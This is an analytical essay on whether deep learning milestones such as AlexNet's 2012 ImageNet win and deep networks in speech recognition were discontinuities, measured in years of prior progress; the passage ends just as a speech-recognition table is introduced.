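# Whether AlphaGo, ImageNet and other deep learning milestones were measured discontinuities

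## How a jump in progress is measured

Discontinuous progress is a sudden advance in a technology, far larger than anyone would have predicted from its earlier trend. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often apply the idea to the landmark results of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. In 2012 one such network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, years before many experts expected a machine to do so. People make similar claims about speech recognition, translation, protein structure, language models and, in 2026, research mathematics.

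A result can shock experts even when it fits the measured trend, because few of them may have been following the measurements, or they may have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Determining whether a result broke the trend requires a series of earlier measurements and a rule for extrapolating from them. The answer bears on a larger dispute about how abruptly AI might go from modest to transformative abilities.

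The main attempt to measure such jumps is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group last updated it substantially in 2020. It covers ships, bridges and explosives as well as computers, and it measures every jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a discontinuity in years of progress. A researcher picks a metric with a history, such as the longest bridge span in the world. For each new record, the researcher decides whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, and over which years it held. The average rate of past progress is the change from the first data point in that period to the last, divided by the time between them. Dividing the new gain by this rate gives the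 number of years the gain would normally have taken. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives the size of the discontinuity in years.

In the group's own example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols, if the metric goes from *y*₀ to *y*₁ in *t* years and the past rate is *r*,

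discontinuity = (*y*₁ − *y*₀) / *r* − *t*.

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithm of the metric. Suppose the metric rose from 500 to 600 over fifty years, an average of 2 units a year. If that rise is treated as steady percentage growth instead of linear growth, the discontinuity is about 74 years rather than 95.

Because of the subtraction at the end, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one step scores zero.

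The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year between 1911 and 1986, reaching 35 kelvin. In 1987 a new compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, raised the record to 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years at the old rate, and AI Impacts lists the compound as a 140-year discontinuity.

The researchers measure a jump only at data points with at least two earlier ones, since a single point has no slope. They leave out points where they suspect that earlier records are missing, and they also exclude first steps from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the first scooter of a given brand, which represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters but is not very informative.

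Jumps of at least ten years count as substantial discontinuities, and jumps of at least a hundred years as large ones. The researchers also call a discontinuity robust, but only when they judge, without using a formula, that it departs clearly from a well-formed trend. They make this distinction because a new point may land far from the best-guess line without being remarkable. This can happen when the earlier data are sparse or scattered, so that several other lines would have fitted about as well.

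### Elo ratings and error rates

Most of the disputed AI results are measured on one of two kinds of scale. The first, common in chess and Go, is the Elo rating, which converts the gap between two players into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who leads by *d* points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game: 0.5 for equal players, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. Ratings rise or fall depending on whether players score above or below expectation. Because a given lead means the same expected score anywhere on the scale, a straight line is the natural first guess at a trend. But the zero point is arbitrary, so ratings can't be used to call one program 20% stronger than another. The size of a jump is better measured in years of earlier progress.

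An error rate is the share of cases that a program gets wrong on a fixed test. Because it cannot fall below zero, the size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. If a program's error falls from 30% to 25% in a year, a linear trend of 5 points a year would reach zero in five years, so even a flawless successor a year later would be a discontinuity of only four years. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every halving of the error as equal, that successor would be a ten-year discontinuity if its error were about 3.4%. On a scale that uses the inverse of the error (the number of cases per mistake), an error of about 8.8% would be enough. For this reason AI Impacts tested AlexNet on all three scales, and found no ten-year discontinuity on any of them.

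### Jumps in level, changes in slope, and surprises

The size of a jump in years measures how far a metric lands above its previous trend, but not how fast it improves afterwards. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, using Royal Navy warships as a proxy for ships in general. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. Land speed records show no ten-year jump when compared with a single straight line through all the records, but the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

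Superconductors had both a jump in level and a change in the rate of progress. After the 1987 jump, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58 kelvin jump would have taken only about ten years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found a sharp change of rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in level is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

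A jump and a change in slope need separate estimates because they can occur together, as recent AI data show. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results not used in the fit. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure a single line did best, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

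The size of a jump is also distinct from how surprising it is. In 1986 physicists understood their theory to rule out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin. The ceramic that broke this limit earned a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, and Grace considers it surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. The intercontinental missile put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic some 500 years ahead of trend, yet by Grace's account an attentive observer could have predicted it. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and a ballistic missile needs a certain minimum speed to cross an ocean, so the record was bound to jump once rockets had the range.

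A commenter on Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough archives and hindsight. The commenter's preferred test was whether the change was abrupt for the people who had to react to it. Progress in large ships, for example, may have been gradual in Europe but abrupt for Tokugawa Japan. This is a fair point about consequences, but it doesn't invalidate the measurement. Forecasters who track the numbers still have good reason to ask whether they could have used those numbers to anticipate a change.

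### How common jumps are

Researchers at AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress and, by 2020, had investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained a substantial discontinuity.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust | Robust and at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

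Ten events caused the 14 discontinuities in the last column, because one event can affect several metrics. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

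Sixteen trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, and they accounted for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. Error rates and playing strength are more like the second group, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps in AI than the overall totals suggest, though six trends is a small sample.

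The researchers looked for trends that they or their correspondents already suspected of jumping, so they treat their rates as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in technology at large. They may also have missed earlier jumps in some trends because they examined only a limited period, but this bias is smaller.

Sempere tried a less selective sample, taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. By his reading, 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the fifty (24%) as big discontinuities and guessed that a third of those, or 4 in 50, would prove large and robust on closer study. His measurements were less reliable, though, because he judged most cases from an encyclopedia entry. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the project had investigated eight of the fifty, nearly all of which Sempere had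 marked as plausible big jumps, and had found discontinuities in three. People seem to find more jumps when they read about an invention than when they plot its progress. Sempere objects that requiring robustness also excludes real jumps with poor records, and he cites the fall in book prices after the printing press.

### Where the method is weak

The size of a jump depends heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly an advance in cost for a given explosive effect. A metric may also mix better methods with heavier spending, so a Go program's Elo rating can jump merely because its developers bought more computers. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the project's list of open questions, which includes the Elo ratings of Go programs, "adjusted for hardware", as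 a particularly important case to check.

The choice of curve can matter as much. AI Impacts assumes that progress is linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow another curve, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. Warship sizes rose along something closer to a hyperbola, which steepens towards a date at which it becomes infinite. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. The period each trend covers matters too. Fitting one long line to the land speed data gives no substantial discontinuities, while fitting several shorter lines gives four, of between 12 and 25 years. The researchers treat a single jump as leaving the old rate of progress unchanged, and two in a row as the start of a new, faster trend.

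All of these choices are harder to check when there are few data points, and AI benchmarks tend to have few. The comparison for AlexNet had only two earlier years. A case from April 2026 shows how much one data point can change the result. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports the AI company Anthropic's estimates for its model Claude Mythos Preview on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend was split at the model Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it was split one model later, at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. With so few points, nobody could tell whether the trend had become steeper or one model was unusually strong.

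Statistical tests help a little. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, fitted separate lines before and after every possible break date and tested whether any pair fit better than a single line by more than chance would explain. One of its two scores had a clear break in December 2025. The evidence for a break in the other score was strongest on the same day, but chance alone would produce evidence that strong about 12% of the time, so the study kept the single line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar approach on simulated data with a known acceleration and could detect it within two to three months. Its estimates still depend on which benchmarks are included. Tests of this kind look for a change in slope, so they do not by themselves give the size of a jump in years.

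The last difficulty is that discontinuities are measured in years of progress, and the amount of progress in a year varies widely between fields. ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, reports estimates by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee that 1,757 technologies improve at rates from 1.9% to 288.8% a year. Over ten years, the slowest would improve by about a fifth and the fastest by a factor of nearly 800,000. An advance in the fastest technology would have to deliver all ten years of improvement at once to count as a substantial discontinuity.

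AI is one of the faster-moving fields. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index since September 2024. A ten-year jump on that trend would take 140 points in one release, while the whole gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is 36 points. On a trend this fast, the finding will therefore almost always be "no substantial discontinuity", even when several years of progress arrive at once. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in chess, for instance, but one program was about four years ahead of the trend.

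## ImageNet 2012: AlexNet's error rate against two earlier years

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 researchers used part of it for an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Every team trained a program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored the programs on a separate set. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers also tried two other measures. One allowed only a single guess, and the other treated confusing two breeds of dog as less serious than confusing a dog with a ship.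 All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error, which was the simplest.

The 2010 and 2011 winners first extracted features that their designers had chosen, such as the directions of edges, from small patches of a photograph. A statistical classifier then learned to sort photographs by those features. AlexNet instead learned its features from the pixels, using a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small learned filters all over an image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters that took five to six days to train on two graphics processors (GPUs).

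### Three, four or six years

The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet reached 16.4%, while the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, reached 26.2%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet with the two earlier winners. The error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet took off another 9.4 points, which would have needed 3.9 years at the old rate, and it did so in one. The discontinuity is therefore

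(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years.

The table below adds AI Impacts' results on the logarithmic and reciprocal scales. It shows the logarithm as the number of times the error has halved, starting from 100%.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Earlier yearly gain | Gain in 2012 | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Halvings of the error | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
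| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years. It considers the last two scales more plausible, because an error rate is unlikely to fall in a straight line. Going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. A straight line through the first two winners would also have reached zero errors by about 2022, which seems unlikely because some of the test photographs have no single obvious subject. The other two curves approach zero without reaching it. But all three pass exactly through the two data points from before AlexNet, so those points can't be used to choose between them.

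On the plain error rate, no possible entry in 2012 could have been a substantial discontinuity. At 2.4 points a year, the 25.8 points of error that remained in 2011 would have taken 10.75 years to eliminate, so even a perfect score in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead of trend. The finding of "under ten years" on this scale is therefore no evidence about AlexNet in particular. A ten-year jump was possible on the other two scales, but it would have required an error rate of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale and about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. AlexNet missed the reciprocal target, the easier of the two, by about three points.

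### Changing the data

The next table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices of data.

| Choice of data | Error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' choice | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet with extra training data (15.3%) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| A single network (18.2%) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| All results on the 2010 test photographs | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| The same photographs, one guess allowed | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
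| Slope from the best non-neural entries, 2010 to 2012 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| The same slope, with extra training data | 9.5 | 13.2 | 18.7 |

The 15.3% error that many accounts quote for AlexNet belongs to a second entry, which combined seven networks, two of them first trained on the whole of ImageNet as it stood in autumn 2011. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives AlexNet's lead as about 11 points, which matches the gap between this entry and the runner-up's 26.2%. Among entries that used only the contest's own photographs, AlexNet's error was 16.4% and its lead was 9.8 points. That AlexNet entry averaged five networks, and one network alone had an error of 18.2%. But the 2010 winner also averaged several models, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

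The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories after the first contest and again before the third. They regard the results as comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on the 2010 photographs, which allows a cleaner comparison. On that test the best error was 28.2% in the 2010 contest, the best published result since then was 25.7%, and their network reached 17.0%. This jump is slightly smaller than the one across the three contests, so the new categories can't have created it. With only one guess allowed, the three errors are 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%, and the jump is larger relative to the earlier gain, which was only 1.4 percentage points.

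AlexNet's lead exceeds ten years of earlier progress only if the best non-neural entry of 2012 is counted in the trend. That entry did slightly worse than the winner of 2011, so including it lowers the older methods' estimated rate of improvement from 2.4 points a year to about one. At that rate, AlexNet is a substantial discontinuity on both of the scales that AI Impacts prefers. The 2012 entries are real evidence about where the older methods were heading, but the change of categories may have made the 2012 test harder. Xerox's research centre won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% and had a rate of 27.1% a year later, and it seems unlikely that its methods had got worse.

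The steeper slope has weaknesses too. Only four teams entered in 2011, and the 2010 winner was not among them. Xerox won by cutting its own error from 33.6% to 25.8%, a gain of 7.8 points in one year. Catching up is easier than setting a record, but if the 2010 winner had returned and improved by a similar amount, AlexNet's jump might have looked ordinary. Sampling error also matters more for the slope than for AlexNet's lead. The 99.9% confidence intervals that Russakovsky and colleagues gave for the 2012 results extend about half a point either side, which is about 5% of AlexNet's 9.8-point lead but about 20% of the 2.4-point yearly gain.

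Krizhevsky and colleagues also tried a much larger test with 10,184 categories, on which they cut the top-5 error from 60.9% to 40.9%. They cite only one earlier figure, which isn't enough to estimate the previous rate of progress, so the 20-point gain can't be converted into years of progress.

### A longer baseline

An older contest, Pascal VOC, ran every year from 2005 to 2012, so it is the obvious place to look for a longer trend. It covered twenty kinds of object, such as cats, sofas and trains. Its organisers scored programs by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high when a program ranks the right answers above the wrong ones. In the classification task, a program had to decide whether a photograph contained a given kind of object. In the detection task, it also had to draw a box around each object of that kind.

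*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2014) compares programs from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test photographs, for which all entries in those years had made predictions. In classification, the best score rose between 2009 and 2012 for all twenty kinds of object, though not in every year. The gains in detection were less consistent. The number of training photographs also grew, from 4,332 in 2008 to 11,540 in 2012, so some of this progress came from data. Still, the older methods were improving at a task much like ImageNet's, which is a reason to doubt that they had stalled by 2012, and so to prefer the 2.4-point slope to the one-point slope.

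AlexNet did not enter Pascal VOC, so this longer trend has no score for AlexNet itself. At the ImageNet workshop in 2012, researchers argued over whether its success would carry over to Pascal's detection task. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) showed that it did in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Their system, R-CNN, picked out around 2,000 regions of each photograph that might contain an object and passed each one through a network of AlexNet's design. It averaged 53.7% on the 2010 test. The best earlier system scored 40.4%, and an older one that used the same method of choosing regions scored 35.1%.

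R-CNN's gain on the Pascal test may have been a larger break than the one at ImageNet. R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 test, while the best contest entry of the year before had averaged about 40.9% over the twenty kinds of object. A gain of 12.4 points in roughly a year is a ten-year discontinuity if the best score had been rising by less than about 1.1 points a year. Girshick and colleagues describe progress between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing methods, but the average since 2005 may well have been faster. R-CNN also learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, about a hundred times as many as its rivals in the contest had from Pascal, so the jump reflects more training data as well as a better method.

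Neural networks were already winning smaller image contests before AlexNet. In 2011 a group of convolutional networks running on GPUs won a traffic sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%. According to Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, this was half the error rate of human test subjects and a sixth of the best non-neural method's. Schmidhuber helped to build the winning system and has an interest in how history treats it, but the contest and its date are a matter of record. In February 2012, months before AlexNet's win, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported new records on several common image tests. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) counts eight international pattern recognition contests won by his team since 2009.

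Krizhevsky and colleagues compare AlexNet's design with that of Cireşan's networks. Anyone following those networks had grounds to expect a strong neural entry at ImageNet once it became feasible to train on that many full-sized photographs. That makes AlexNet less surprising, but it does not make its jump smaller, because traffic signs and handwritten digits are narrow subjects, and nobody could have used error rates on them to forecast the error rate on 1,000 categories.

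### A jump or a steeper trend

The contest ran for another five years after AlexNet. The table combines the results in Russakovsky and colleagues' account with later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Points removed per year | Share of error removed per year | Photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
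| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 15 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 21% | 44 |

AlexNet cut the error rate by nearly twice as many percentage points as any later winner, but its proportional gain was not unusual. It removed 36% of the remaining error, and the next three winners removed 29%, 43% and 47%. Every later winner also raised the number of photographs per mistake by more than AlexNet did. On these last two scales, which AI Impacts prefers, 2012 looks like the first year of a much steeper trend. The error fell by 9% in the single year before AlexNet and by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015. At the later rate, AlexNet's improvement equals slightly less than one year of progress.

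The change of slope is better established than the jump. The earlier slope is based on only one interval, from 2010 to 2011, but the error rate then fell from 16.4% to 3.57% in three years, so fast that no plausible correction to the 2010 and 2011 figures would make the two rates of progress match. The main reservation is that some of the faster progress probably came from more teams working on the problem. Twenty-one teams took part in the first three contests combined, 24 in 2013 alone, and 36 in 2014, by which time almost all used convolutional networks.

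Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster GPUs and larger datasets. The size of their network depended mostly on GPU memory and on how long they were willing to wait for it to train. A forecaster who believed them would have predicted the steeper slope from 2012 onwards, even though it could not have been foreseen from the earlier winning scores.

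A comparison with people also suggests that the pace changed. In a test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without special training had a median error of 19% on the labelling task. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that. The better of two people who had practised on the categories got 5.1% wrong, and a program beat that in 2015. AI Impacts estimates that it took about 14 years to get from early image classifiers to the untrained human level, and then three years to reach the trained level. Both human benchmarks come from very few people, so the dates could be off by a year or so.

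Progress slowed after 2015 on all three scales. The organisers retired the classification task in 2017, when the best programs' error rate was less than half that of the practised human and little room for improvement remained.

### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Winning error rates reflect both better methods and greater use of computing power. To separate the two, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of published designs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the arithmetic operations required. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. A 2018 version of ShuffleNet needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over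 the same period.

The 44-fold figure depends on details of training. AlexNet reached almost all of its accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of accuracy target matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that AlexNet's accuracy soon became an easy target, which early designs could reach with a little more compute. They add that a harder target makes progress in methods look faster. In their model, the halving time ranged from 7.7 months for an easy target to less than one month for a very hard one.

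Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a single model to the published results of 124 vision systems, with terms for compute, data and year of publication. They estimate that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well within that interval. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to better methods and 35% to more compute. They attribute a larger share to compute for later systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the nine-month figure alongside a similar estimate of 8.4 months for language models.

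Neither analysis can show a jump in 2012, because both start from AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume a constant rate of improvement, and warn against reading their result as evidence that the rate was constant. Neither analysis estimates how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach an error of 16.4%, which is what measuring a jump would require. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed, but they did not try to measure by how much. They suggest that the first system to achieve a new ability might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. A 100-fold gain from AlexNet would equal about nine years of progress at the rate they found for later years, or five years at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate. But the 100-fold figure is a guess, and the proper baseline, the rate of progress before 2012, is unknown.

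Later work on language models suggests that this missing figure may not have a single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the individual improvements it tested saved little compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gain it could reconstruct, and the savings from both grew with the scale of training. The measured rate of progress therefore depended strongly on which older method served as the reference. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly argue that in vision, hand-designed methods do not scale as well as learned ones. If they are right, AlexNet's efficiency advantage would have been modest on a few thousand photographs and very large on a million, and the number of years of progress it represented would depend on the scale of the comparison.

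## Speech recognition: deep networks against earlier word error rates

Deep networks came into use in speech recognition shortly before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and speech recognition has a longer record of earlier scores than ImageNet. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "I said it was in the car" and a program writes "I said is in the old car", it has got one word wrong, dropped one and added one, so its word error rate is 3/7, or 43%.

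The best result in an April 1995 evaluation on Switchboard was also a 43% error rate, according to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University. Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. It became the field's standard hard test because people on the telephone hesitate, repeat themselves and correct themselves mid-sentence. *Learning string edit distance* reports that state-of-the-art systems in summer 1996 had error rates above 45% on Switchboard and below 5% on text read aloud.

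### What the networks replaced

For decades, most speech recognisers combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. Such a recogniser cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a few dozen numbers that describe its frequencies. It treats every speech sound as a short chain of states, typically three. The hidden Markov model gives the probability of staying in a state or moving to the next, so a word can match whether the speaker says it quickly or slowly. The Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, gives the probability that a state would produce the numbers in a slice. A separate language model estimates how likely each sequence of words is, and the program searches for the sequence that best fits both the sound and the language.

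The deep networks of 2011 replaced the Gaussian mixtures but kept the hidden Markov model and the language model. A network took as input a slice of audio together with its neighbours and estimated the probability of each of several thousand states.

The trend in error rates before 2011 already includes some progress from neural networks. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) recall in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that researchers had some success with small networks two decades earlier, but mostly ended up using them to supply extra input to Gaussian systems. Stolcke, Chen and colleagues (2006) describe one such system from 2004 in *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW*. Adding the networks' output cut its error rate from 20.3% to 18.3%. The team had first expected the training to take 18 months and had to find shortcuts.

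### Three points a year until 2004

The US standards institute NIST ran regular contests in transcribing telephone calls. The table shows leading results from 1995 to 2004.

| Date | Word error rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 43% | Switchboard |
| Autumn 1997 | 35.1% | Switchboard-II, a later collection |
| March 2000 | 19.3% | Switchboard half of the 2000 test |
| Spring 2003 | 20.4% | 2003 test |
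| October 2004 | 15.2% | 2004 test |

These figures are not directly comparable because the tests varied in difficulty. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Hain, Woodland and colleagues, reports that the Cambridge University program that scored 19.3% in 2000 got 32.5% of the words wrong in the Switchboard-II calls from the 1998 test. Most of the apparent fall between 1997 and 2000 therefore probably came from easier conversations.

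Comparisons on a fixed test are more reliable. Cambridge's error on the whole 1998 test fell from 39.5% with its 1998 program to 35.0% with its 2000 program, or 3.0 percentage points a year. On the 2003 test, the best contest entry scored 20.4% and IBM's 2004 system scored 16.1%, as Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006) report in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*. That is a fall of 2.9 points a year from spring 2003 to October 2004. The mixed series in the table also falls 2.9 points a year from its first entry to its last. The agreement is partly luck, since the intervals are short and the choice of systems matters, but three points a year is a reasonable estimate.

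More training data accounted for much of the progress at the end of this period. The EARS programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2002 to 2004, paid for thousands of hours of new recordings. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports that the team had 2,300 hours of transcribed calls in 2004, up from 370, a sixfold increase that a field cannot expect every year. The team's error on a fixed test fell from 17.5% to 13.5%. Chen and colleagues found that extra data alone cut one system's error from 30.2% to 25.9%, about as much as a year's improvements in method.

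Progress after 2004 is harder to establish. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists contests in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009, but all used recordings of meetings, so the official telephone series stops seven years before the first deep network result. In 2015, IBM's researchers still gave their 15.2% from 2004 as the best result of the Gaussian method, which fits the common view that speech recognition had stalled. But the funding programme and the telephone contest had also ended, so the slow years may partly reflect less effort and less measurement.

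### The 2011 network and three baselines

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) compares a deep network with a Gaussian system trained on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls. On the part of the 2003 test drawn from Fisher, a newer collection of calls, the Gaussian system had a word error rate of 27.4% and the network 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. Hinton and colleagues give the same figures and add results on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test.

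| System | Training data | 2000 test | 2003 test (Fisher calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, single pass | 309 hours | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same network after refinements | 309 hours | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, several passes | 2,000 hours | 17.1% | 18.6% |

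A hidden layer is a layer of units between a network's input and its output. The second and third systems both had 45.1 million adjustable parameters, so the large drop in word error rate between them is good evidence that arranging the units in more hidden layers helped.

The system in the last row used the older method but had more than six times as much training data. It also went over each recording several times, adjusted itself to each speaker's voice, and combined several transcripts. It scored 18.6% on the 2003 test, so the network's advance over it was only a tenth of a percentage point.

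The 2011 network did worse than the best systems of 2004. Prasad and colleagues got an error rate of 17.9% on the same Fisher calls with an unfinished version of their system, before adding training methods that cut more than two further points on another test. IBM's 16.1% is for the whole 2003 test, which also contains harder calls. If the Fisher calls were easier for IBM's system by the same proportion as for Prasad and colleagues' system, IBM would have scored about 13.4% on them. By that rough estimate, the 2011 network made over a third more errors than the best 2004 system.

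The Gaussian system that Seide and colleagues beat was weak by contest standards. Its word error rate on the 2000 test was 23.6%, compared with 19.3% for Cambridge's system eleven years earlier, which had only 265 hours of training data. The Gaussian system did worse because Seide and colleagues allowed a single pass and no adjustment to the speaker, while contest teams used every technique they could fit into the time limit. In IBM's 2004 system, later passes cut the error rate on the 2003 test from 28.0% after the first pass to 16.1%, without any deep network.

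A single-pass comparison is still the right way to isolate the effect of the network. It would also show how far a network could lower the record error rate if its gain added to those from speaker adjustment and repeated passes, but the other experiments that Hinton and colleagues review suggest that the gains overlap. The network cut errors by 33% on Switchboard and 23% on Google's voice input, where the Gaussian system did not adjust to the speaker. It cut them by only 9% on YouTube videos (from 52.3% to 47.6%) and 7% on broadcast news (from 18.8% to 17.5%), where the Gaussian system did adjust. These are only four tasks, and they differ in other ways, including the amount of data. But the pattern makes sense if a deep network learns for itself some of what engineers had previously built in by hand, as Hinton and colleagues suggest.

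### The jump in years

Converting the 2011 result into years of progress requires two assumptions. The first is that the right comparison is between the two systems that used the same data. Both date from the same year, so there is no elapsed time to subtract. The second is that the Gaussian method would have kept improving at its pre-2004 pace. The next table applies three estimates of that pace to the fall in word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%.

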